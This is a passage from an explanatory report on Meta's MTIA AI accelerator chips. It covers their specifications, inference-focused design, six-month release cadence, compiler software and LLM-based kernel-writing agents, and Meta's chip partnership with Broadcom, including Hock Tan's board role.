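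Early tests of the chip went well. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta received the first 12 from TSMC on 1 September 2026 and that their performance was within 2 to 3% of its simulations. Engineers immediately ran Meta's models on them, as well as models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta vice president Yee Jiun Song said the tests showed no obvious design flaws but that months of debugging and optimisation remained, as 杨 reported.

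The close match suggests that the finished chip behaves as Meta designed it to, which makes the specifications more credible. It does not show how many tokens per second the chip produces on a real model, or what each token costs.

Song also said that MTIA 450 is for general inference rather than the market in extremely fast responses. Some chips for that market keep the weights in SRAM, which takes a lot of silicon. With 256 MB of SRAM per chip, as on MTIA 200, the 50 GB model would fill nearly 200 chips. One MTIA 450 can hold it in less than a fifth of its HBM.

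### MTIA 500: more memory and smaller chiplets

MTIA 500 has 50% more bandwidth than MTIA 450 and 43% more 4-bit speed, for 21% more power. The percentage gains in bandwidth and speed are smaller than those from MTIA 400 to 450, but XPU.pub points out that the absolute gains are about the same. Each step added 9.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 9 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic.

The bigger change is in capacity. Meta advertises up to 80% more memory, which is the increase for the 512 GB version, while the 384 GB version has only a third more. If each user's conversation takes up 2 GB, MTIA 500 has room for 167 to 231 users alongside the 50 GB model, compared with 119 on MTIA 450.

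Reading MTIA 500's full 512 GB memory takes 18.6 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 15.7 milliseconds for MTIA 450's 288 GB. Each user would therefore get a slightly slower answer than on a full MTIA 450, but MTIA 500 would produce about 64% more tokens in total. An operator who preferred faster answers could leave some of the memory empty.

Meta divided the computing hardware among four smaller chiplets, arranged two by two, instead of two large ones. It presents this as an extension of its modular approach. Smaller chiplets tend to waste less silicon, because a manufacturing defect spoils a smaller piece. But data has to cross more boundaries between chiplets, which can add delay and use more power.

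The specifications of MTIA 500 are less certain than those of the other chips. In mid-September 2026, 杨 reported that Meta still needed about a month to finish the design. The size of the scale-up domain might also change from the 72 chips listed in Meta's March table. ServeTheHome reported after the August talk that the design of MTIA 500 would emphasize scaling more, in line with an industry trend towards domains of more than 72 chips.

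### The 25-fold and 4.5-fold gains

Meta says that computing speed rises 25-fold and HBM bandwidth 4.5-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, and presents this as evidence for its strategy of releasing new chips often. Both figures match its specifications, but the first compares 8-bit arithmetic on MTIA 300 with 4-bit arithmetic on MTIA 500.

| MTIA 500 compared with MTIA 300 | Increase | Increase per watt |
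|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 8.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 4-bit compared with 8-bit arithmetic | 25 times | 11.8 times |

Measured in the same number format, computing speed rises about 8.3-fold. Most of that comes from MTIA 400, which is five times as fast as its predecessor. MTIA 450 and 500 together add another 67%. The remaining threefold increase comes from using 4-bit numbers.

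Meta could still benefit from the 25-fold increase if a model works well in four bits and the job depends mainly on arithmetic, as prefill does. Decode would gain much less. Its maximum speed for one user would rise about ninefold, because moving a model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly halves the data to read and the memory is 4.5 times as fast.

The 4.5-fold increase in bandwidth does not depend on a change of format. But thermal design power also rises 2.1-fold, so bandwidth per watt only roughly doubles. All of that gain comes from MTIA 450 and 500, since MTIA 400 has almost exactly the same bandwidth per watt as MTIA 300.

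These comparisons are between single chips, and MTIA 500 is a much larger product, with four compute chiplets and about twice as much memory. It probably costs considerably more to make. Without prices, the specifications can't show how much cheaper Meta's inference will become, and peak figures are a poor guide to how well its software will use the hardware.

### What "inference first" gives up

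Meta calls its approach to MTIA 450 and 500 "inference first". It optimises the chips for generative inference and treats other work, including training generative models, as secondary.

Arithmetic is usually the main limit in training, unlike in decode, because each step processes millions of tokens and the chip uses every weight it reads for many of them. Engineers train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, because coarse rounding can wipe out the many tiny corrections that training makes. In these formats, MTIA 450 is only 17% faster than MTIA 400, and its power is also 17% higher.

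Suppose Meta wanted to train a model with 100 billion parameters on four million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 quintillion per step. At their 16-bit peaks, fourteen racks of 72 chips each would need at least 0.79 seconds per step with MTIA 400 and 0.68 seconds with MTIA 450. Meta would pay for the MTIA 450's memory, which is twice as fast, but get little benefit from it.

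For a model like the one in the training example, the modest gain in arithmetic matters more than the slower scale-out network, even though racks have to add up their gradients after each step. Each rack could divide 200 GB of gradients among its 72 chips, and each chip would then send about 5.6 GB to other racks. This would take 56 milliseconds at 100 GB/s, and some of it could happen during the computation. Meta explains that MTIA 300 had the faster network because of its small groups and the demands of recommendation models.

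Meta accepts these disadvantages because it expects to need far more inference. Song said in March that the company saw "inference demand exploding", Cherney reported. A model trained once may have to answer requests from billions of people, so even a small saving on each answer adds up.

Technical difficulties also played a part. Meta had been planning a chip called Olympus for both training and inference, which 杨 says was due in 2028 or 2029. In February 2026 The Information reported that Meta had scrapped it after several development problems, according to Tech Brew (2026). Song later gave cost as one of the main reasons, calling a 30% higher price for a combined chip unacceptable.

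Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) give a less flattering explanation in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*. They write that the chip and package design was too ambitious and that the software was far from ready. Olympus was meant to use technology from Rivos, a start-up that Meta bought in 2025 for more than $2.5 billion. Its cores worked more like a GPU's than like MTIA's, so Meta would have had to adapt much of its software.

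Both explanations may be true, since a chip with difficult packaging and unfinished software is also likely to be expensive. But the cancellation probably did not cause Meta to focus MTIA 450 and 500 on inference. Meta published detailed specifications for both chips only a month after the report about Olympus, so it must have chosen their priorities earlier. The cancellation mainly affects the chips that come after them. Ma and colleagues say Meta will keep its existing architecture up to MTIA 600.

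Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said in March 2026 that the company still planned to develop a chip for training generative models, according to Bloomberg Law. Reuters' *Meta Plans 4 New In-House Chips for Data Center Eco-System* (2026) reported that Song also expected the focus to widen from inference to training. Ma and colleagues describe a new project called Phoebe that would use Rivos technology. Meta plans to send the Phoebe design to the manufacturer in 2028, though some people at the company think it might cancel this chip too.

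## How can Meta bring out a new chip about every six months?

Meta can aim for a new chip every six months because it develops several at once and reuses much of each design in the next. A single chip still often takes about two years from first plans to production. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share their racks and network, and one set of software translates models for every generation. Published tests show that this software works well on MTIA 200. Meta has released fewer results for newer chips, and none identified as coming from MTIA 400, 450 or 500.

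The short interval is meant to reduce the risk that a chip is out of date when it arrives. Designers have to guess which models Meta will run two years later, and they guessed partly wrong for both MTIA 200 and MTIA 300. Meta says it can release a new chip "every six months or less", while the industry typically launches a new AI chip every one to two years. Frequent releases let Meta correct a wrong guess sooner and adopt new memory, packaging and manufacturing processes as they become available.

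### Overlapping projects

The time between releases is not the time it takes to develop a chip. Suppose every chip needs 15 months of design and then nine months of testing and preparation, which is about as long as MTIA 200 needed after its first finished silicon. If Meta starts a new project every six months, the schedule looks like this:

| Chip | Design starts | First silicon | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
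| A | Month 0 | Month 15 | Month 24 |
| B | Month 6 | Month 21 | Month 30 |
| C | Month 12 | Month 27 | Month 36 |
| D | Month 18 | Month 33 | Month 42 |

Each chip takes two years, but from month 24 a new one goes into production every six months. Meta has to staff four projects at once to do this. In month 22, for example, its engineers would be testing chips A and B while designing C and D.

Meta's real projects overlap in much the same way. In March 2026, MTIA 300 was in production, MTIA 400 had finished its laboratory tests, and MTIA 450 and 500 were still to come. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a July Reuters report that Meta would start producing another of its chips in September, presumably MTIA 400. According to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026), by mid-September Meta was testing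 MTIA 450 and had almost finished designing MTIA 500.

Overlapping projects shorten the wait for a chip that suits a new kind of model. Suppose the new model appears just after Meta has settled the plans for chip A. If Meta started a project only every two years, the first chip designed with that model in mind would arrive in month 48. If it started one every six months, that first chip would be chip B, which would arrive in month 30. To respond even faster, Meta has to shorten the projects themselves. If reusing old parts cut each project to 15 months, chip B would arrive in month 21.

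### Replacing one chiplet at a time

Meta builds its accelerators from separate chiplets for computing, networking, and input and output. It says it can upgrade each kind separately and so make improvements "in months rather than years". To change part of a single large chip, engineers have to check the whole layout again, and the manufacturer needs a new set of masks, the stencils used to print circuits onto silicon. With chiplets, engineers can redesign one and reuse the others unchanged. They still have to test the new package as a whole, because a faster computing chiplet changes how much heat and data the others have to handle.

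Meta has not said which chiplets it has carried over unchanged. But the scale-up bandwidth of the three later chips exactly matches the capacity of MTIA 300's twelve network interfaces, so Meta may have used much the same network chiplet in all four chips.

The computing chiplets have changed more, in number, size and speed. They are also the parts that Meta has to adapt when AI models change, as with the move to 4-bit numbers.

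Chiplets in the same package can come from different manufacturing processes. In MTIA 300, the computing chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process and the input and output circuits use an older 5-nanometre one. Arithmetic circuits gain a lot from a newer process because more of them fit in the same area. The circuits that drive signals over wires shrink much less, so making them in the newest process would cost more with little benefit. Meta can move the computing chiplet to a better process without redesigning the network chiplets.

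### One rack for three chips

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 use the same chassis, racks and network. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, which exchange data through switches on a shared backplane. When a new chip is ready, Meta can put it in the same rack design instead of designing and testing another with its own cabling, power supply and switches. MTIA 300 uses a different rack, with 16 chips, so MTIA 450 is the first chip to benefit.

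A shared rack has to suit the most demanding chip that will go into it. At their thermal design power, 72 MTIA 400 chips produce 86 kilowatts of heat and 72 MTIA 500 chips produce 122. Meta must either have built the first racks with over 40% more power and cooling than MTIA 400 needs, or plan to upgrade them later. Meta would also have to change the network to connect MTIA 500 chips in groups of more than 72.

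Cooling can delay a new chip as much as its design can, as Meta found when it turned to GPUs in 2022. Many older buildings have no pipes to bring cold water to the racks, and it would be hard to cool 72 such powerful chips packed closely together with fans alone.

For these buildings, Meta uses air-assisted liquid cooling. Pumps push liquid past the chips and on to a radiator in a neighbouring rack. Fans blow air from the room through the radiator, and the cooled liquid flows back to the chips. The building's existing air conditioning then removes the heat from the room. Meta says this allows "rapid deployment in legacy data centers", while newer buildings can connect MTIA 400 directly to their own liquid cooling. However, the cooling racks take up floor space and the fans use electricity. The capacity of the room's air conditioning also limits how many of these racks an older building can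 hold.

### From a PyTorch model to a running kernel

New hardware is of little use until Meta's models run on it. Meta therefore tries to confine chip-specific details to the lower layers of its software, so that engineers can keep writing ordinary PyTorch.

Suppose a model adds two lists of a million numbers and puts each sum through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On MTIA 200, this small piece of the model would go through the following steps:

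1. A PyTorch tool called torch.compile follows the program and records its operations as a graph. Here the graph contains an addition and a sigmoid.
2. TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler, fuses the two operations into one kernel. Separate kernels would read both lists, write the sums to memory, read them back and write the results. With 16-bit numbers, that moves 10 MB of data. The fused kernel moves only 6 MB because it never stores the sums in main memory.
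3. TorchInductor writes this kernel in Triton. The code describes what to do with one block of numbers, for example 1,024 of them, and repeats it for about a thousand blocks.
4. The MTIA compiler assigns each operation to a circuit. The fabric interface can fetch the blocks because they lie in a regular pattern in memory, and the SIMD engine can do the addition and the sigmoid. Anything that these circuits can't handle goes to the slower RISC-V cores.
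5. The compiler sets up queues in each processing element's local memory, so that new blocks can arrive while the element works on earlier ones. It also divides the blocks among the 64 elements, about 16 for each.
6. Standard compiler tools turn the result into machine code for the RISC-V cores, and MTIA's runtime software loads it onto the chip and starts it.

The first three steps are largely the same for a GPU. Zhu and colleagues report that the MTIA version of TorchInductor shares most of its logic with the open-source GPU versions. A new MTIA chip should therefore require changes mainly to the last three steps. Meta says its engineers do not have to rewrite models for MTIA and that it runs some production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time.

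If a model is spread over several chips, the runtime software also schedules the exchanges between them, which HCCL carries out.

Language models also run through vLLM, the program that manages requests from many users. Meta has written a plug-in that connects vLLM to MTIA's compiler and replaces important operations, such as attention, with kernels made for MTIA. This gives Meta vLLM's batching and its separation of prefill from decode without building them itself. When outside developers add a new language model to vLLM, Meta can use that work too, if MTIA has kernels for all the model's operations.

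### How well Triton works on MTIA 200

The best evidence about the compiler comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested it on MTIA 200. The main difficulty was that Triton was designed for GPUs, whose hardware does much of the scheduling and memory management that MTIA 200 leaves to software. Meta's earlier language, KNYFE, exposed these details to programmers and produced fast kernels, but only the most experienced programmers could use it comfortably, and Meta abandoned it.

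Even a simple choice about how to divide work between processing elements can greatly affect speed. In the attention stage of a language model, the calculation for each token covers only the tokens before it, so later rows of the calculation take longer. Suppose eight rows take 1 to 8 units of time and two processing elements share them. If the first element takes rows 1 to 4 and the second takes rows 5 to 8, they need 10 and 26 units, and the first waits for the second. If one takes rows 1, 4, 5 and 8 and the other takes the rest, both finish in 18. On a production workload, this zigzag arrangement was up to 80% faster than giving each element a block of consecutive rows.

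Zhu and colleagues also checked how much of PyTorch the compiler could handle. They collected the operations in ten of Meta's models, with the data sizes and number formats the models used, and ran PyTorch's tests on each combination. About 94.5% passed for inference and 94.7% for training. They attribute most failures to hardware limits.

Results were more mixed for kernels written for GPUs. Of the 16 that engineers moved to MTIA, five needed some rewriting. Three of these needed only small changes, two because they calculated memory addresses in a way that the fast data-moving circuits could not handle, and one because it gave slightly different numerical results. The other two were so complex that engineers had to optimise them again for MTIA.

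Several kernels also contained hidden mistakes that left some unused values undefined. Certain GPUs happened to set these values to zero, but MTIA left whatever was already in memory, which caused wrong results and attempts to read data that did not exist. After engineers corrected them, the kernels worked on both types of hardware.

In a separate test, kernels that TorchInductor generated for training a recommendation model were 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced. The whole model processed only 4% more queries per second, because these kernels accounted for a small part of its running time. Zhu and colleagues do not say which MTIA chip they used.

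These results show that engineers can program an unusual chip efficiently in a familiar language. But Meta had worked on MTIA 200 for years by then, and a good compiler for that chip doesn't prove that the next one will be easy to support. Early tests of MTIA 450 provide some evidence that it can be. Engineers could run Meta's models on the first samples immediately, so much of the software must have been ready before the chip was.

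### AI agents that write kernels

When the compiler doesn't know how to build an operation, someone has to write a kernel for it. If even one operation that prepares the input data is missing on MTIA, Meta may have to run that preparation on separate CPU servers and send the results over the network. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by a team at Meta, gives an example from a production model running on MTIA. The slowest 1% of requests took 61 milliseconds when the machine making the request prepared the data itself, and 97 milliseconds when separate CPU servers did.

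Meta has built two systems in which language models write the missing kernels. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, TritorX, which aims to cover as many PyTorch operations as possible and does not try to make them fast.

For each operation, TritorX gives a language model the official description and three examples of finished kernels. A checking program rejects code that breaks MTIA's rules or passes the work to an existing PyTorch function instead of doing it itself. TritorX then compiles the kernel, runs it on an MTIA chip and compares the results with those from a CPU. If any step fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to 15 times in each of three attempts.

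TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operations, or 84.7%. A kernel counted only if it passed every test for its operation, and there were more than 20,000 tests in all. Using 200 chips, the system finished 95% of a run in two hours, though the hardest operations took another six to eight. The 84.7% combines several runs; a single run produced working kernels for 72.0% of operations with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and 55.3% with Meta's own model.

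Hammond and colleagues describe hardware with an eight-by-eight grid, so they presumably used MTIA 200. They also ran GPT-OSS once against a software simulation of a future chip, which they do not name, and it solved 73.1% of the operations, almost the same as on the existing chip. Meta can apparently start filling gaps in the software and reporting problems to the chip's designers before the manufacturer has made the first sample. However, a simulation that checks whether kernels are correct does not show how fast they will run.

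On four complete models, including a small language model, TritorX produced correct kernels for 80 to 87% of the operations. Even 90% coverage is not enough to run a model, so engineers would still have to write the missing kernels or use existing ones.

The second system, KernelEvolve, optimizes kernels for speed as well as correctness. It prompts a language model to write several versions of a kernel and compares each with ordinary PyTorch. Faster kernels score higher, and incorrect ones score zero. The system then prompts the model to improve promising versions, using the errors and measurements from earlier attempts, and may repeat this hundreds of times. Because language models' training data contains little about MTIA, Meta includes technical documents about the chip with each request.

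The team tested KernelEvolve on one Nvidia GPU, one AMD GPU and "MTIA v3", which is probably MTIA 300. It produced correct kernels for all 160 operations on all three chips. This result is not directly comparable with TritorX's 84.7%, because the team chose a much smaller set of fairly simple operations.

The speed tests include two operations that prepare data for recommendation models. MapId replaces long IDs with short ones, and MBDT sorts values such as ages into numbered ranges.

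| | MTIA 200 | MTIA v3 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch operations missing for MapId | 5 | 3 |
| MapId speed (PyTorch = 1) | 0.78 to 4.07 | 0.80 to 1.36 |
| PyTorch operations missing for MBDT | 2 | 1 |
| MBDT speed (PyTorch = 1) | 2.94 to 9.25 | 2.31 to 3.09 |

KernelEvolve helped less on the newer MTIA v3 than on MTIA 200, mainly because ordinary PyTorch already ran much faster on v3. For MapId with 10,000 known IDs and a batch of 10,000, PyTorch took 1.69 milliseconds on MTIA 200 and 0.06 on MTIA v3. The new kernels were slower than PyTorch for a few input sizes, and Meta uses PyTorch for those.

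The largest speed-ups also need careful interpretation. For one kind of convolution, a calculation that looks for patterns in a user's recent activity, the generated kernel was over six times as fast as PyTorch's standard version on MTIA v3. On Nvidia's H100, it was only 2.3 times as fast as the standard version, which Nvidia has spent years improving, so there was less left to gain. A big improvement on MTIA is partly due to slow existing software, and doesn't mean the chip is faster than a GPU.

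Together, these tests suggest that AI agents can do much of the routine work of supporting a new chip. KernelEvolve is the stronger evidence for Meta's six-month plan because its team also measured kernels on a chip newer than MTIA 200. Neither paper reports how long it took to get a complete set of production models running well on a new generation.

### What the pace costs

Meta has to support every chip it has installed as well as the one it is launching. If it kept each chip for five years, it would have two or three types in service at a time with a release every two years, and ten with a release every six months. Each type needs its own compiler settings, firmware, spare parts and tests, and Meta also has several generations of Nvidia and AMD GPUs to support.

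Tuning the kernels is a large part of this work. *KernelEvolve* estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of hardware, and says that a new hardware generation every 12 to 18 months already makes earlier optimisations useless. If 200 important kernels took four weeks each, every new chip would require 16 years of work. Meta would need 32 experts to finish that in six months, when the next chip would arrive. It therefore wants AI agents to do the job in hours.

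But Hammond and colleagues expect AI to produce more kernels than people can review, especially with several generations of hardware in use. They conclude that Meta needs automatic tests reliable enough to replace human review. PyTorch's standard tests may not be enough, since TritorX's team found that kernels that passed them sometimes failed on data from real models.

Engineers also have less time to get the best out of each chip. Meta needed eight months to get one of its main advertising models running well on MTIA 200. On a six-month schedule, a newer chip would have arrived before that work was finished. Some of the improvements would carry over to the newer chip, but others, such as those that depended on the size of the SRAM, might not.

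The cost of design is harder to estimate. In the earlier invented example, one design broke even at 200,000 chips, so four separate designs would need 800,000. If reusing chiplets and racks halved the cost of each design, the total would fall to 400,000.

Meta argues that reuse keeps these costs low and that better-suited chips can make up for the rest. The argument is reasonable, especially for MTIA 450 and 500, which go into racks that Meta has already designed. But Meta has not published the cost of a generation or how much reuse saves, so outsiders can't check whether two modest improvements a year are worth more than one large one.

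Ma and colleagues are more critical of how Meta runs its hardware projects. They write that the company often changes its plans and cancels designs, and that some suppliers now prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's chips. They also say that Meta's six-monthly performance review, in which it removes the lowest-rated 10 to 15% of staff, encourages managers to choose quick and visible projects. Their account relies partly on unnamed current and former employees and covers Meta's GPU servers as well as MTIA. The complaint about suppliers is still serious, because Meta wants new chips, memory and packaging every six months.

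The quick schedule also depends on making only small changes from one chip to the next. Meta is keeping the same basic architecture up to MTIA 600, so it can reuse both chiplets and software. A larger change, like the one it planned for Olympus, would probably take longer.

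## What does Broadcom do, and how has its role grown?

Broadcom, best known for networking chips, helps Meta turn its designs into accelerators that TSMC can manufacture. Meta's payments to Broadcom rose from about $500 million in 2023 to $2.3 billion in 2025, although these sums probably cover network equipment as well as work on MTIA. In April 2026, Meta and Broadcom agreed to develop several more generations of MTIA together, starting with more than one gigawatt of chips. Broadcom's role in the 2023 and 2024 chips is much less clear.

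### How three companies divide the work

A company that wants its own chip rarely does everything itself. It usually decides what the chip should do and hires a design partner to work out the detailed layout and supply ready-made circuits. A third company, called a foundry, makes the silicon. A chip with a circuit for multiplying matrices, for example, would typically go through these steps:

1. Architects choose how many multipliers the circuit should have and simulate the chip running the company's own models.
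2. Logic designers write a precise description of the circuit in a language that resembles computer code. It sets out which numbers the circuit reads, multiplies and stores at each tick of the clock. Other engineers test the description thoroughly, because correcting a mistake in finished silicon can take months.
3. Physical designers turn the description into transistors and wires at exact positions. At 1.35 GHz, the speed of MTIA 200, a signal has 0.74 nanoseconds to complete each stage of its journey. If one stage takes 0.8 nanoseconds, the designers have to shorten the path or slow the chip to 1.25 GHz.
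4. They add ready-made blocks for jobs that most accelerators share, such as reading HBM or sending data over a cable.
5. Package designers work out how the chiplets and memory stacks fit together, how power reaches them and how heat gets out.
6. The foundry makes masks from the finished layout and prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The foundry or a packaging company then assembles the chips.

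The customer normally does the architecture and often the logic. The design partner handles the layout, the ready-made blocks and the package.

Ready-made blocks are a large part of what a design partner sells. For example, a chip needs a circuit called a SerDes to send 100 gigabits per second along one pair of wires. The circuit combines many slow streams of bits into one fast stream for sending, and splits incoming fast streams back into slow ones. An 800-gigabit interface often uses eight fast streams in each direction, so the twelve interfaces on MTIA 300 would need 96 in each direction. At this speed the signal arrives badly distorted, and the receiving circuit has to reconstruct the original bits. Engineers must also redesign the circuit for each new manufacturing process. A company like Broadcom can spread the cost of this work over its own network chips and those of many customers,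 while Meta would have to recover it from MTIA alone.

For MTIA, the known division is as follows:

| Part of the work | Company |
|---|---|
| Architecture, including the processing elements and message engines | Meta |
| Compilers, kernels, firmware and communication software | Meta |
| Chip design, packaging and networking | Broadcom, working with Meta |
| Ethernet technology for connecting clusters | Broadcom |
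| Manufacturing | TSMC |

The table's third row comes from Meta's announcement of the April 2026 agreement. Meta did not explain where its share of the chip design ends, but it said the partnership builds on Broadcom's "XPU platform", a technology for creating custom accelerators. This suggests the usual arrangement, in which the partner provides tested blocks and design methods and the customer provides the architecture.

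It is also unclear whose circuits are in the two network chiplets of MTIA 300. Broadcom sells its own network interfaces and may have supplied some of the technology. But Meta's engineers designed features such as the express doorbells for their own software, so the chiplets are probably not a standard Broadcom product.

TSMC manufactures the chips for every generation, but the companies have not said whether Meta or Broadcom orders them. In many such projects, the design partner buys wafers from the foundry and sells finished chips to the customer at a markup. In others, the customer pays the foundry directly and pays the partner only for its services and technology. This affects how to read Meta's accounts, because under the first arrangement its payments to Broadcom would include the cost of manufacturing.

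### Broadcom and the chips of 2023 and 2024

In March 2026 Meta called MTIA a family of "homegrown" chips that it developed "in close partnership with Broadcom". Taken literally, this includes MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, but Meta was writing mainly about its four new chips and did not say what Broadcom contributed to each generation.

The best evidence from the time is a Reuters story, *Meta adds exec from key chip partner to board*, published on 14 February 2024, two months before Meta announced MTIA 200. In it, Cherney and Nellis (2024) described Broadcom as a key partner in Meta's effort to design its own chips. They also reported, from a regulatory filing, that Meta had spent about $500 million on Broadcom's components and design services in 2023. They did not mention MTIA or any particular chip.

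Broadcom was therefore very probably working on chips for Meta by 2023. Meta is very unlikely to have been paying for the design of MTIA 100 that year, because TSMC's first MTIA 100 chips were already packaged in August 2021. Meta was probably completing MTIA 200 in 2023, and it may also have started on MTIA 300, since its chips often take two years from first plans to production. The design services could have been for MTIA 200, MTIA 300 or both.

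Judging by the designs, Broadcom's role seems to have grown most with MTIA 300. That chip's chiplets, HBM and built-in network interfaces required far more packaging and networking expertise than the older chips did, and Meta now says it gets that expertise from Broadcom. But this is an inference, and Broadcom could also have done the physical layout of a simpler chip.

The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) calls MTIA 300 "the first chip in the programme". This more likely means the first of the four chips that Meta had announced a month earlier than the first chip Broadcom worked on, because the article uses "the programme" to mean MTIA as a whole, which began with MTIA 100.

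Meta's March article was about MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, so its description of a close partnership with Broadcom is direct evidence that Broadcom worked on these chips. The description does not show whether Broadcom did more on some of them than on others.

### From $500 million to $2.3 billion

Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document for shareholders. That is 4.6 times what it paid in 2023. The total covers components bought directly and indirectly, and design, development and engineering services.

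The increase fits MTIA's history, since in 2025 Meta was preparing MTIA 300 for production and developing its successors. But Meta was also building data centres very quickly. These need network switches whether the accelerators come from Meta or Nvidia, and Broadcom is a major supplier of switch chips. The payments therefore reflect growth in the whole relationship and set only a rough upper limit on what Broadcom earned from MTIA. If Meta pays TSMC separately, that limit would be too low for the total cost of the chips.

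The Next Web reports that Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for 2026, almost 60 times what it paid Broadcom in 2025.

### The agreement of 14 April 2026

Meta and Broadcom announced on 14 April 2026 that they would develop "multiple generations" of MTIA chips together. The Next Web reports that the agreement runs through 2029, two years beyond the planned deployment of MTIA 500, so it must be meant to cover later chips too. Meta did not name any in its announcement.

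The agreement includes a first commitment to hardware that will use more than one gigawatt of electrical power. Meta calls this the first phase of a "multi-gigawatt rollout", but the commitment doesn't cover the later phases, which are only planned. Meta also included the usual warning to investors not to rely on its forward-looking statements.

Neither company announced a price. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) calls the partnership multibillion-dollar and cites an unnamed person who expected the full rollout to be worth billions of dollars. These figures are too vague to show how much Broadcom will earn. That will depend heavily on whether it sells finished chips or only its services, and on how many switches and other network parts Meta buys.

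Broadcom works on chip design and advanced packaging for Meta's accelerators. It will also provide Ethernet technology to connect Meta's growing clusters. Because Ethernet is an open standard, Meta could in principle buy switches from other companies even while Broadcom helps design the chips.

Broadcom also said the new MTIA silicon would be the industry's first custom AI chip to use a 2-nanometre process, The Next Web reported. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer to the size of any part of the chip. A newer process usually saves space and power, but each wafer costs more.

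In The Next Web's account of the announcement, Broadcom does not say which MTIA generation uses the 2-nanometre process. The 2-nanometre chip cannot be MTIA 300, whose compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process. It could be another of the chips announced in March 2026 or one that Meta has yet to announce.

### Hock Tan's roles

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, joined Meta's board on 14 February 2024. Meta (2024) announced his election alongside that of John Arnold, a former energy trader. Zuckerberg said that directors with deep knowledge of silicon and energy infrastructure would help Meta carry out its long-term plans as it focused on building artificial general intelligence.

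Tan's two positions created a conflict of interest. As a director, he had to act in the interest of Meta's shareholders, while as Broadcom's chief executive he gained when Meta bought more from Broadcom or paid higher prices. He also sat on the audit and privacy committee, which normally reviews Meta's transactions with companies linked to its directors. If a committee member has an interest in a transaction, Meta's rules require that member to withdraw from the review or another committee to handle it. Meta's board considered the Broadcom payments and decided they did not interfere with Tan's independent judgement.

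On 8 April 2026, six days before the agreement became public, Tan told Meta that he would not stand for re-election. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), the official notice to investors, gives no reason. But Meta wrote in its announcement of the agreement that Tan would leave the board and become an adviser "given the scale of this expanded partnership". His term ran until the annual meeting on 27 May.

Stock-exchange rules may have been part of the reason. Nasdaq generally does not consider a director independent if they run a company that gets more than 5% of its revenue from the firm on whose board they sit. Payments of $2.3 billion are below that limit for Broadcom, whose revenue is more than $46 billion. But several gigawatts of MTIA hardware could bring Meta's payments much closer to the limit or beyond it, and Tan had to be independent to stay on the audit committee. Meta has not given this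 explanation.

As an adviser, Tan is to guide Meta's plans for custom chips and help shape its investments in infrastructure. He no longer has a vote on the board, but he still has a financial interest. If Meta had to choose between Broadcom and a competitor for a future chip, or between designing a block itself and buying one, Tan would be advising on a decision that directly affected Broadcom's sales. But few people know more about what Broadcom and TSMC can deliver, and when.

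Tan's departure from Meta's board will probably also make the relationship harder to follow. Meta has disclosed its payments to Broadcom because companies must report large transactions in which a director has an interest. Once he has been off the board for long enough, Meta will no longer have to disclose these payments.

### What Meta gains and what it pays

Broadcom mainly saves Meta time. Releasing a new chip every six months means working on several physical designs at once, each with memory and network circuits that work in the latest manufacturing process. If Meta hired its own team to do this, the team would have to learn on real products, where one failed circuit block can delay the whole chip.

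Meta might accept a high fee to avoid delays, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that Broadcom's profit adds $2,000 to the cost of each chip and that Meta needs 300,000 chips a year, for a total fee of $600 million. An inexperienced in-house team might do the same work for $300 million, saving Meta $300 million a year. But if each chip saves $5,000 compared with a GPU and the team delivers six months late, Meta loses the savings on 150,000 chips, or $750 million. It would take two and a half years of lower fees to make up for that delay. The argument for paying Broadcom weakens as Meta buys more chips and its own engineers gain experience.

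A major bank estimates that Meta could save $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*). That is 3.7 times what Meta paid Broadcom in 2025. Meta will have to deploy MTIA 450 and 500 on time to come close to that figure.

Broadcom may also help with supply. It orders chips from TSMC for several large customers, so it should have more influence over scarce manufacturing and packaging capacity than Meta would with MTIA alone. A long agreement gives Broadcom a reason to reserve engineers and capacity for Meta. That is especially useful if, as Ma and colleagues wrote, Meta's frequent changes of plan have led some suppliers to prefer its competitors.

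Those competitors are also the main risk in the relationship. Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, reported strong demand for custom chips in September. Broadcom has worked for years on Google's TPU accelerators, and if it runs short of engineers or packaging capacity, Meta will have to compete with Google and others for them. Meta would also find it hard to leave Broadcom halfway through a design. Another partner would have to replace Broadcom's blocks with its own, redo much of the layout and test the whole chip again, which could easily take longer than the six months between generations.

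The commitment reduces Meta's freedom. In 2022 Meta could drop a disappointing inference chip and order GPUs instead. Now that it has promised more than a gigawatt, it might have to pay Broadcom even if a new chip performs badly or Meta's models change. The size of this risk depends on unpublished terms, such as whether Meta can move the commitment from one chip generation to another.

### MediaTek, Qualcomm and Arm

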